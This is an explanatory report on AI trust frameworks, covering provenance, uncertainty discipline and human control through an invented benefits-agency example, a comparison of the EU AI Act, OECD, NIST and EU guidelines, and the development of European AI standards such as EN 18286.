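# Trust frameworks for AI systems: provenance, uncertainty discipline and human control as design principles

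## What provenance, uncertainty discipline and human control mean

A trust framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of principles, requirements and checks for deciding when people can safely rely on an AI system. Governments, standards bodies and companies have published many since the late 2010s, and four have been particularly influential. An expert group of the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles the same year and updated them in 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and the European Union passed its AI Act, the only one of the four that is law, in 2024. The frameworks differ in length and wording, but three demands recur. Provenance requires that people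 can find out where a system's data, outputs and actions came from. Uncertainty discipline, as this report calls it, requires that a system's stated confidence should not exceed what its accuracy warrants. Human control requires that people can understand, correct and stop the system.

An invented example helps explain provenance, uncertainty discipline and human control. A public agency pays a benefit to people on low incomes. Its AI assistant reads applicants' documents and recommends whether to grant or refuse each of 1,000 applications a week, and caseworkers make the final decisions. Of those 1,000 recommendations, 80 are wrong, including refusals for people who qualify and grants for people who don't. Nobody knows at the time which 80 are wrong.

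### Trust and trustworthiness

The standard definitions of trust come from research on organisations and on automation. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that they will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. *Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) adapts the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both definitions treat trust as a state of mind and require that the person has something at stake.

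Here, trust means a person's willingness to rely on a system when they would lose something by being wrong. Trustworthiness is the set of properties, of the system and of the organisation that runs it, that would justify such reliance. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, criticise the literature for often using the two words interchangeably, and they show why this is harmful. People can misuse a system because they trust it when it doesn't deserve trust, or leave a good tool unused because they distrust it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that an actor may trust another from direct knowledge, on a third party's word, or by inference from past behaviour, and warns that the last of these is open to manipulation.

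In the benefits example, a caseworker who follows every recommendation makes 80 wrong decisions a week, while one who ignores the assistant discards 920 correct recommendations and redoes all the work. More trust would help the second caseworker but not the first. The sensible aim is therefore to match reliance to the system's actual reliability, case by case where possible. Lee and See already had this aim in 2004, in an article subtitled "Designing for Appropriate Reliance". The essay *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations* (2021) instead proposes to make AI trustworthy by lowering users' trust in it. This has some appeal as a corrective to salesmanship, but distrusting all 1,000 recommendations equally fits the system no better than trusting them all equally.

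The evidence that transparency builds trust is mixed. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics, and 108 of them did so under transparency and explainability. Many assumed the link without evidence. Where there was evidence, explanations sometimes made people more willing to trust a system, but transparency sometimes made them less willing.

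Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) point out in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that a user may accept a correct answer because she looked at the evidence or because the interface made deferring feel natural. She behaves the same way in both cases but has good grounds only in the first. Drawing on earlier research, *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026), which concerns AI tools for teachers, lists what people must be able to do for their trust to be appropriate: understand what a system can do, observe its state, intervene, and recognise uncertainty. Provenance, uncertainty discipline and human control are ways of giving people these abilities.

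### Provenance

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of data, a model, an output or an action. Research World's *In the Age of AI, Every Insight Needs a Chain of Custody* paraphrases the definition from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, as information about the entities, activities and people behind a thing that lets others assess its quality and reliability. For a model, Gray (2024) asks in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms* where the training data came from, who made which assumptions and why, and who owns the model and can modify it. For a single recommendation, provenance includes which document the assistant read and which edition of the benefit rules it applied.

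*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods for AI agents (systems that act through software tools as well as answer questions), argues that tracing exists to serve particular purposes. Someone should be able to check whether evidence supports a claim, find out what contributed to it, reconstruct a run for review, and repair what went wrong. Collecting records is not enough to make these tasks possible.

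Suppose the assistant recommends refusal because an applicant earns 1,940 euros a month, above the limit. The recommendation links to the payslip line that gives this figure, and the record includes the model version and the rule. This meets the provenance principle because a caseworker can confirm the reason in seconds, and an appeal body can do so a year later.

Now suppose the link leads to the right payslip and the figure 1,940 appears in it, but as the total for two months. Someone who searches the file for the number will find it and accept the citation. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers written by AI research agents, states that the presence of a value in a source is a poor proxy for its provenance. The study also found that most of the numbers a cautious automatic checker could not verify were traceable, so a reader who treats "not verified" as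 "false" will discard sound work.

Even a perfect provenance record does not guarantee a correct answer. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), on software projects in which AI agents write most of the code, treats where something came from and whether a step was justified as separate questions. An assistant can cite the correct line of the correct payslip and then apply last year's income limit. The record is still useful because it shows exactly how the assistant reached the wrong answer.

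### Uncertainty discipline

"Uncertainty discipline" is a label of convenience, not an established standard. It covers measuring how certain a system can be, expressing no more certainty than that, and abstaining when certainty is too low. One criterion in Kang, Yang and Amin's (2025) *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* is "epistemic prudence", which requires a system to recognise the limits of its knowledge and flag uncertain or high-risk cases for human review. Karnatak and colleagues ask for a stricter "epistemic humility", which requires the system to tell the user what to do about a limitation and to maintain its warning when the user questions the answer or asks for confirmation. Humility in this sense is separate from accuracy, since a system can overstate its certainty in a correct answer or properly flag a wrong one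 as unverified.

Gray uses the usual distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from natural variation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Among borrowers with the same finances, some will default and some won't, and no amount of data removes that uncertainty. A lender with few records on a minority group also has epistemic uncertainty, because it doesn't know how likely default is in that group. A cautious algorithm that combines both kinds into one number will reject applicants from that group, because the number doesn't separate missing knowledge from natural variation.

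Gray gives the example of BASH-GN, an online tool that estimates the risk of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. For one set of inputs it returned "30.9% - low risk", a figure that looks disciplined because of its decimal place. Without an interval, a reader can't tell whether the estimate is stable (29 to 33%, for example) or so uncertain that a doctor should disregard the tool (5 to 95%). A reader could also take the figure to be a share of similar patients, of the patient's nights or of the time asleep. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise argues that even a numerically accurate probability from an AI agent has little practical value if the user can't tell whether it concerns a fact, the risk of an action or the reliability of the agent's plan. An interval that is labelled with what it refers to, and that widens when data are thin, would meet the principle.

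The benefits agency could fail more simply, by printing "AI can make mistakes" under every recommendation. The warning is true, but because it appears under all 1,000, it doesn't help anyone find the 80. A more useful note on one application would say, "Income uncertain, the March payslip is unreadable; ask for a new copy before deciding."

### Human control

Human control is people's actual ability to direct, correct and stop a system, and their responsibility for doing so. It differs from human oversight, the legal and organisational arrangement by which named people monitor a system and can intervene. An agency can have this arrangement even when people lack the actual ability to direct, correct or stop the system.

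Wang and Liu, in *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible*, explain why responsibility belongs in the definition. People come to depend on a system because it performs well, and this dependence gives them a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, responsibility is too fragmented for anyone to answer for it. As a remedy, Wang and Liu propose meaningful human control, a philosophical theory that requires the system's behaviour to respond to human values and moral reasons, and its actions to be clearly traceable to responsible people.

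Small firms sometimes do this without any theory. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, a 2026 study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, reports how workers treat AI output when accuracy or reputation is at stake. They described checks that decide whether an output can be used outside the firm, rather than trust as a settled attitude. The chief executive of an outdoor recreation company let AI write drafts but required someone to check the facts before use. A partner in a law firm refused to rely on AI for current law because nobody could verify how up to date it was. These people could reject AI output, knew enough to do so, and regarded the result as their own responsibility.

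Air France Flight 447, which Gray also discusses, shows how control can exist in form only. In 2009 the tubes that measure airspeed froze over on an Airbus A330 flying between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. Without reliable speed data, the autopilot disengaged and left the aircraft to the two pilots in the cockpit. They had full authority but were unused to flying by hand at 38,000 feet. They made a series of errors and stalled the aircraft, and everyone on board died. The same loss of real control can happen in an office. If one caseworker has to sign off all 1,000 recommendations in a 40-hour week, she has 2.4 minutes for each, including time to read the documents, and her signature will be on every decision whether or not she had time to make it.

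### How the three depend on each other

Suppose the caseworkers have time to thoroughly check 100 of the week's 1,000 recommendations, and that a thorough check always exposes an error. If they choose at random, they should expect to find 8 of the 80 errors. If the assistant attaches a confidence signal to each recommendation, and we generously assume that all 80 errors are among the 100 with the lowest confidence, checking those 100 finds every error. With real signals, the caseworkers will find somewhere between 8 and 80.

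The signal alone is not enough to find an error, though. A caseworker who opens a doubtful case and sees no link to the documents behind it has to review the application from scratch, which may cut her checks from 100 a week to 20. If she finds the error but cannot change the outcome, the applicant is no better off. Provenance also affects confidence because, as Gray notes, doubt about where information came from is a reason to doubt the output. Specialists seem to ask for the combination unprompted. In *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (2026), experts who study tissue damage from drugs and chemicals wanted citations, confidence scores and direct links to the underlying data.

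These dependencies matter most when an output becomes an action, such as a payment or a letter of refusal. *TRACE* (2026), a schema for recording the grounds on which an AI agent may act, uses a simulated flood rescue as an example. A drone sends observations, a predictive model estimates whether a route will work for a rescue boat, a software gate decides which actions may proceed, and a human incident commander approves the high-stakes ones. The model estimates a high chance of success, but the conditions are outside the range in which its forecasts have declared support. The gate therefore holds the boat back and clears only a limited action to gather more evidence. That clearance does not count as indirect permission to send the boat. The revised forecast gets its own record because it rests on different grounds.

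The rescue example shows that designers can write down such a rule, but it includes no measured results on whether the rule improves rescues. The rule is easy to apply to the benefits agency. If the agency has tested its assistant only on salaried workers, the assistant should not automatically send a refusal to a self-employed fisherman, even if it states 95% confidence.

### Where the official frameworks put them

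None of the four frameworks is organized under these three headings. The table shows where each topic appears. Articles 10 and 12 to 15 of the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, including those that authorities use to judge eligibility for public benefits. Article 50 applies more broadly.

| Framework | Provenance | Uncertainty discipline | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | Traceability, under "transparency"; data quality and integrity, under "privacy and data governance" | Partly explicit: an indication of how likely errors are, under "accuracy"; open communication about limitations, under "transparency" | "Human agency and oversight", the first of seven requirements |
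| OECD principles (2019, updated 2024) | Traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, under "accountability" | Implied: information about capabilities and limitations, under "transparency and explainability" | Capacity for human agency and oversight; means to override, repair or decommission a system |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Provenance of training data, under "accountable and transparent" | Partly explicit: measures of uncertainty in testing; documentation of a system's "knowledge limits" | Documented processes for human oversight; mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system |
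| EU AI Act (2024) | Origin of data (Article 10); automatic logs (Article 12); machine-readable marking of AI-generated content (Article 50) | Implied: instructions that state accuracy and limitations (Article 13); an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15) | Human oversight (Article 14), with a description of the oversight measures in the instructions (Article 13) |

Provenance and human control are easy to find. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, explains that the expert group made traceability one of three components of transparency, alongside explainability and open communication about limitations. The AI Act goes further: according to *From Principles to Practice* (2024), it requires high-risk systems to have a built-in technical capacity for automatic logging throughout their lifetime.

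The frameworks cover uncertainty least well. Where a framework mentions only "accuracy", the natural reading is a figure for the whole system, and a statement that the benefits assistant is right 92% of the time would satisfy it. The caseworker needs to know how uncertain the result is for the application in front of her. None of the AI Act's articles in the table expressly requires a confidence value for each output. The 2019 guidelines come closer with their sentence on the likelihood of errors, but they are not binding. Kang and colleagues argue more broadly that the OECD principles give the "why" and the "what" of trustworthy AI without the "how". How serious that vagueness is depends on whether anyone can turn the principles into requirements that a system could fail.

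### The objection that nobody can trust software

Some philosophers reject talk of trust in AI altogether. Mark Ryan argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that trust in the full sense requires a trustee that has emotional states or can bear responsibility, and that AI meets neither condition. People can still have a rational expectation that AI will perform, which Ryan calls reliance. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had served on the EU expert group, argued more bluntly in a 2019 newspaper article, *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*, that only humans can be trustworthy and that the phrase "trustworthy AI" serves as marketing. The worry is that if people learn to speak of trusting the machine, they may stop asking about those who built it.

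Duenser and Douglas report a reply that concedes most of this objection. It holds that people rely on the technology and trust its supplier, and that everyday talk of trusting a system does not distinguish the two. That seems right, and it is why trustworthiness has to include properties of the operator as well as of the software. The objection corrects the use of the word "trust", but the caseworker still has to decide whether to rely on recommendation number 417.

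*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that trustworthiness is a relation people live and experience, not something a system acquires by meeting legal, ethical and technical standards. It draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through relationships with others. Standards can entirely miss how people experience a system. An explanation may satisfy a transparency requirement and mean nothing to the person it affects, and people with a history of surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust a fully compliant system. The paper proposes working with communities throughout a system's life. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) similarly attributes the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to four conflicting worldviews rather than to a technical gap.

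The relational argument is strongest for the applicants, who did not choose the assistant, can't inspect it, and are harmed by a wrong refusal. A certificate gives them little, and a design that considers only the caseworker's reliance on the assistant can fail them. But good relations don't replace evidence either. An agency could consult every community it serves, win their confidence, and still get 80 recommendations a week wrong without knowing it.

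Alglave (2026) argues in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* that users grant trust, so designers can't build it in and can only offer justification for relying on the system. This position survives both objections. Her test case is her grandmother renewing a passport through an AI interface. The justifications she lists include proof of who applied, checks against the official requirements, a practical way to challenge a rejection, and manual handling when the system is uncertain or breaks down. Karnatak and colleagues likewise ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. One of their conditions is that the system treat users and affected communities as people whose knowledge counts, which covers part of the relational point. They admit that their framework states principles and has no scoring method.

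Alglave quotes a NIST definition under which an entity is trustworthy only if sufficient evidence supports the claim that it is. This is a stricter standard than actually being reliable. To meet it, the benefits agency would have to show how it knows that 80 recommendations a week are wrong rather than 200.

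## Writing each principle as a requirement that can fail a test

The benefits agency has to specify what counts as wrong, who does the counting and on which cases before it can show that 80 of its recommendations are wrong each week, rather than 200. Most published principles don't specify these things. Nearly any vendor could agree that "outputs should be traceable", and it is hard to describe a system that would clearly violate that principle.

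### The charge of vagueness

Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) is the best-known statement of the complaint. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and the lists had come to resemble the four principles of medical ethics (respect people's autonomy, do good, avoid harm, be just). Mittelstadt argues that those principles work in medicine because doctors and patients share an aim, and doctors owe patients a duty to pursue it. Generations of practice have also settled what the principles mean in particular cases, hospitals have routines for applying them, and doctors who ignore them can lose their licences. AI developers have little of this, so their agreement on wording can hide deep disagreement about what to do.

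Some parts of the argument fit the benefits agency better than others. The parties do lack a common aim, since applicants want the money they are legally entitled to, the agency wants to stay within its budget, and the vendor wants a renewed contract. But unlike most software firms, a public agency already owes applicants legal duties, and applicants can appeal its decisions. The law on accountability has also changed since 2019. Under the AI Act, providers that breach the high-risk requirements will face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, but these requirements don't apply yet, and each member state decides how far to fine public authorities. Mittelstadt's point about missing methods is the most useful part of the argument today because people can work on developing those methods.

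Luke Munn went further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022). He calls the principles meaningless, because people contest them or can't apply them; isolated, because the industry and the degree courses that feed it largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. He adds that they divert money and attention from better work. "Toothless" was a fair description of most voluntary codes, but it is harder to accept that all the principles are meaningless. Two officials with opposite theories of human control can still agree that a caseworker has none if the software overwrites her corrections, and a requirement can start from clear cases like that one. Munn's own alternatives include closer attention to accuracy and auditing, and an auditor needs a criterion. He is right, though, that turning a social concept into a technical rule is difficult. Some of the concept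 usually gets lost, and people who check only the rule won't notice.

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the Act wrongly equates a system's trustworthiness with the acceptability of its risks. Suppose officials tolerate 80 errors a week because caseworkers working alone used to make 100. The risk may be acceptable, but an applicant still has no particular reason to rely on the recommendation in her own case. Acceptable risk may still be a workable line between pass and fail, which a law needs, but meeting that standard does not show that a system is trustworthy. An agency that meets the Act's requirement on human oversight can say so, but should not call its assistant trustworthy on that basis.

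Medical ethics had to deal with vague principles decades earlier. In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson argued that people can apply a general norm by specifying it, which means adding who must do what, when, where and by what means. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress took the idea into later editions of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the textbook that is the source of the four principles. On this view, "outputs are traceable" is as vague as "drive carefully" and needs the kind of detail that a speed limit gives for a particular road.

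That reply only works if somebody writes the specification. Specification is also open to abuse, because many incompatible rules can pass as versions of the same principle, and an agency may pick one that it already meets. For example, "traceable" could come to mean only that the system saves a file. The disagreement that worries Mittelstadt therefore remains, but it becomes a disagreement about a written number, which an applicant's lawyer can attack.

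### From principle to requirement

A requirement has to specify the object under test, the conditions of use, the measure, the threshold, the evidence, the person who checks, and the consequence of failure. If it leaves out any of these, the vendor can fill it in after the test to suit the result. For example, if the conditions of use are missing, the vendor can report a traceability score from clean PDF files, which does not show how well the system performs on photographed payslips.

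The European Commission applies a similar discipline to draft standards. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that its officials work from a checklist. The wording of a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.

The table specifies three principles for the benefits assistant. The agency and the thresholds are invented, and a real agency would debate each threshold.

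| | "Outputs are traceable" | "The system is honest about uncertainty" | "A human stays in control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Every figure and rule that a recommendation cites | The "high confidence" mark on a recommendation | The caseworker and the assistant together |
| Conditions of use | Live cases, including photographed documents, until the time for appeal runs out | Live cases, with separate counts for salaried and self-employed applicants | A normal week's caseload, with caseworkers unaware of which cases are tests |
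| Measure | Share of recommendations whose figures and rules a stranger can find from the record alone, used in the right sense | Share of marked recommendations that are wrong | Share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers correct before the letter goes out; time needed to stop the assistant |
| Threshold | At least 98% | At most 2% in each group, with at least 700 of the 1,000 marked | At least 75%, or 60 of the 80; one hour |
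| Evidence | A random sample of 500 each quarter, with at most 4 failures | Full review of a random sample of marked cases | Known errors that testers plant among ordinary cases; a stop drill |
| Who checks | An auditor from outside the benefits department | A statistician whom the vendor doesn't pay | The agency's inspectorate |
| If it fails | The vendor repairs the links, and no refusal goes out without a manual check until a new sample passes | The assistant stops marking cases in that group | The agency cuts the caseload per person or switches the assistant off |

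The phrase "in the right sense" is there to catch errors like the two-month payslip total cited as monthly income.

The sample size and the number of failures allowed determine how often the test passes a bad assistant or fails a good one. Suppose the auditor draws 150 recommendations and passes the assistant only if all 150 are traceable. If 2% of all recommendations were untraceable, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.98^150, or about 5%, so a clean sample is good evidence that the true rate is lower. But an excellent assistant, with only 0.5% untraceable, would fail this test 53% of the time (1 − 0.995^150). With 500 recommendations and up to 4 failures allowed, an assistant at 2% would pass about 3% of the time and the excellent one would fail about 11% of the time, but the auditor would have to check more than three times as many recommendations.

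The problem is worse for small groups. If 20 self-employed people apply each week, the agency receives 260 of their cases in a quarter, too few for a sample of 500. The agency can wait longer, accept weaker evidence, or withhold the mark from self-employed applicants until it knows more.

The requirement on uncertainty has two numbers because an assistant could meet a limit on errors in marked cases by never marking anything "high confidence". The floor of 700 marked cases prevents this. If 700 cases are marked and 2% of them are wrong, the marked cases contain 14 errors and the 300 unmarked ones contain the other 66. Caseworkers who thoroughly check 100 randomly chosen unmarked cases should find 22 errors, compared with 8 if they choose at random from all 1,000.

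The object is the most important entry in the table for human control. A vendor can demonstrate that the override button works, but whether a caseworker catches 60 of 80 errors also depends on her workload, her training and whether her manager minds when she disagrees with the assistant, none of which a test of the software alone would cover.

### Who sets the threshold

Suppose the permitted error rate in marked cases were lowered from 2% to 1%. The assistant would have to be more selective, so the floor of 700 marked cases a week would also have to be lowered, say to 500. The marked cases would then contain five of the 80 errors instead of 14. But 500 cases would be unmarked instead of 300. If every unmarked case gets a thorough check, the agency would need 200 more checks a week, and its present staff can manage 100 in total.

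The stricter threshold thus prevents up to nine errors a week, but handling the extra cases would require roughly tripling the present staff's capacity or making everyone wait longer. A statistician can calculate this trade-off using data from the vendor, but neither has any special authority to decide whether it is worth making. That depends on how bad it is to wrongly refuse a family its rent money, compared with paying someone who doesn't qualify or keeping a thousand others waiting. A single accuracy figure hides the problem because it counts a wrong refusal and a wrong grant as equal.

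The choice therefore belongs to the people accountable for the policy. That means the legislature if it has legislated on the question, and otherwise the head of the agency, after hearing from applicants as well as the vendor. They should record the number, the reason for it, and the name of whoever decided. If nobody decides, the assistant will use the default the vendor's engineers chose, which involves the same value judgement.

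### How a European standard gains legal effect

The AI Act leaves much of this specification to standards bodies. The arrangement dates from 1985, when the EU began limiting product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to European standards. EN 18286 was the first AI standard to complete this process.

1. **The law states the requirement.** Article 17 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and so on.
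2. **The Commission requests standards.** It sent its request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, and amended it in 2025 after the Act had passed.
3. **A committee writes the draft.** CEN and CENELEC had set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI in 2021. Seven Commission officials follow its work. They explain the law to the experts but neither draft nor vote.
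4. **The public comments and the members vote.** Anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national body. In Germany, comments on EN 18286 closed on 20 April 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German body's entry for the draft. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, by Digital Policy Alert's chronology.
5. **The Commission assesses the standard and cites it.** If satisfied, it publishes a reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. For EN 18286 it did so through an implementing decision that took effect on 14 October 2026.
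6. **Providers gain a presumption of conformity.** Authorities must presume that a provider who follows the cited standard complies with the law that the standard covers.

A provider may prove compliance without following the standard. However, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter that opened an inquiry in September 2025, points out that following the standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. The Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them. If a cited standard proves inadequate, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

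The European Commission's revised request to the standards bodies also limits the presumption to the requirements that a cited standard covers. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that EN 18286 covers Article 17. A vendor could follow the standard, benefit from the presumption, and still supply an assistant whose recommendations nobody can trace, because traceability falls under other articles.

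### What providers can follow now, and from when they must

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a set of requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation and helped to draft the standard, praises it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) for turning legal requirements into practical processes that someone can verify. Verifiable processes are an improvement on a list of principles, but an inspector who verifies a process learns that the vendor tests its assistant, not necessarily that the assistant does well in the test.

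Europe needed its own standard here because the Commission had rejected the international one, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. The Commission found that its overall objective and definition of risk differed from those of the AI Act. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, in practice on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An undiscovered wrong refusal, for example, may be a small risk to the agency but a large one to the applicant.

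The standards closer to the three principles are still drafts, as the prefix "pr" indicates. prEN 18228 covers risk management, and the prEN 18229 series, "AI trustworthiness framework", covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A vendor can learn from a draft but gains no presumption of conformity by following it. The drafts are also late. The Commission reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

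Even if a standard on human oversight arrived on time, it could not contain everything in the table's last column. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of a company. (EN 18286 is an odd fit for that rule, but Article 17 is itself about the organisation.) The agency decides whether a caseworker has 2.4 minutes or 20 for each file. As the deployer, it is responsible under the Act for that side of oversight and must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency will have to write its own test for this.

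The late standards have also delayed the law. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The preamble to that law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in employment, education or law enforcement, must now comply from 2 December 2027. AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU product law has until 2 August 2028.

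The benefits assistant is high-risk because of its use, so a new one must comply from December 2027. For a system already in service, the duties generally apply only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. But the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring their existing systems into compliance, and according to Mondaq, it is unclear whether the Omnibus changes that timetable. An agency buying an assistant today can avoid the uncertainty by putting its own requirements into the contract.

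### The voluntary route in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibilities, describes the system and its context, measures the risks and acts on them. The framework lists outcomes to aim for under each function but expressly does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, leaving that to the organisation or to any laws and norms that apply to it.

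NIST thereby avoids setting moral thresholds, which would be awkward for a technical agency, but without thresholds nobody can fail the framework as such. It has no official citation, presumption of conformity or penalty, and two agencies could both say they follow it while one tolerates 14 errors among its marked cases and the other 140. A buyer can fix this by choosing measures from the framework, attaching thresholds and making them a condition of payment. The framework is a useful list of questions for whoever fills in the seven rows, but until someone fills them in, Munn's word "toothless" applies to it.

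### Whether standards bodies should make value choices

European standards have the legal force that NIST's framework lacks, so it matters more who writes them. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that EU law should exclude some subjects from standardisation, including the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights. The Ombudsman's letter of September 2025 likewise recognises that the AI standards involve "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should be designed and used. Engineers have long set limits that trade safety against cost for products such as lifts and toys, but the subject matter here is new, and no test can establish how many wrong refusals are compatible with a right to social assistance.

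The inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group objected that the public cannot find out who sits on JTC 21, whom the members work for or what they discuss, and that large technology companies dominate it. It wanted affiliations, minutes and working documents published, and consultants to name their clients.

In its reply of February 2026, the Commission defends the process. It says that standardisation is a private activity that works by consensus, and that it checks the outcome before giving it legal effect. A draft has no legal effect until then, so the Commission argues that the case law on public access to harmonised standards does not extend to drafts or minutes. It also argues that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It says that industry has the technical knowledge,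 and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would shut out companies that provide AI systems. It adds that anyone can comment during the public enquiry.

The point about expertise is sound, but it answers only part of the complaint, because a rule that made experts disclose their employers and clients would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Its argument about legal effect also has a weakness, because the committee chooses the thresholds before a standard becomes law. Participants may use what they hear in meetings, but the code of conduct forbids them to reveal who else attended or whom those people worked for. An applicant who wonders why a standard on traceability tolerates a certain failure rate may therefore be unable to find out who proposed it.

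On the balance of interests, the Commission cites a survey from spring 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded. If only 74 of the 146 belonged to those groups, the smallest possible majority, and all 49 non-respondents came from industry, the groups' true share would be 38%. This worst case is probably too pessimistic, but the Commission can't rule it out because it holds no official figures and the membership list omits affiliations. The "independents" may also include consultants with industry clients, which was one of the complaint's concerns.

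Attendance also does not guarantee influence. The Commission points out that an association of small businesses leads the working group behind EN 18286 and that the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. It also funds some of this participation, with average yearly grants of 1.37 million euros to ANEC and 366,000 euros to ETUC for all their standardisation work. But it concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

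The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was only partly satisfied. In a letter of 30 April (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026), she credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the work. She also noted that the Court had ruled on access to finished standards but taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, so the case law does not settle the matter for the Commission. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's arguments above predate that request.

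More transparency would show who makes the value choices but wouldn't change who makes them. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) proposes that standards fix the minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, and that people with local legitimacy decide what result is good enough. For the benefits agency, a standard would prescribe how to count wrong recommendations and require the vendor to publish the count for each group of applicants, while the legislature or the agency would choose between a 1% and a 2% threshold. This fits the seven rows well, because most of them are technical and the threshold is not. But it would be hard for small agencies. An agency with no statistician and a deadline to meet will probably accept the setting the vendor recommends.

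## Recording where data, models, answers and actions come from

Each quarter, an auditor checks whether the benefits assistant meets its traceability requirement by drawing 500 recommendations and trying to find every figure and rule they cite, using only the record. This works only if the vendor's engineers built the assistant to record the right information. If the software didn't record which edition of the income rules it had loaded on a given day, nobody can reconstruct that a year later.

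### The record behind one recommendation

The standard vocabulary for such records is PROV, which the W3C published in 2013. It has three basic terms. An *entity* is a thing, such as a scanned payslip or a figure. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An *agent* is a person (such as a caseworker), organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity. PROV also defines relations between them. An activity can use or generate an entity, one entity can derive from another, and one agent can act on behalf of another.

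A PROV record for application number 417 could contain the following.

| Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated | Agent responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload, 2 March | None | Scan of the payslip | Applicant |
| Reading | Scan; the assistant's configuration | Monthly income of 1,940 euros, from line 14 of the scan | Assistant, on behalf of the agency |
| Comparison | Income figure; 2026 income limit; configuration | Recommendation to refuse | Assistant, on behalf of the agency |
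| Review | Recommendation; scan | Decision to refuse | Caseworker, on behalf of the agency |
| Dispatch, 5 March | Decision; letter template | Letter to the applicant | Agency |

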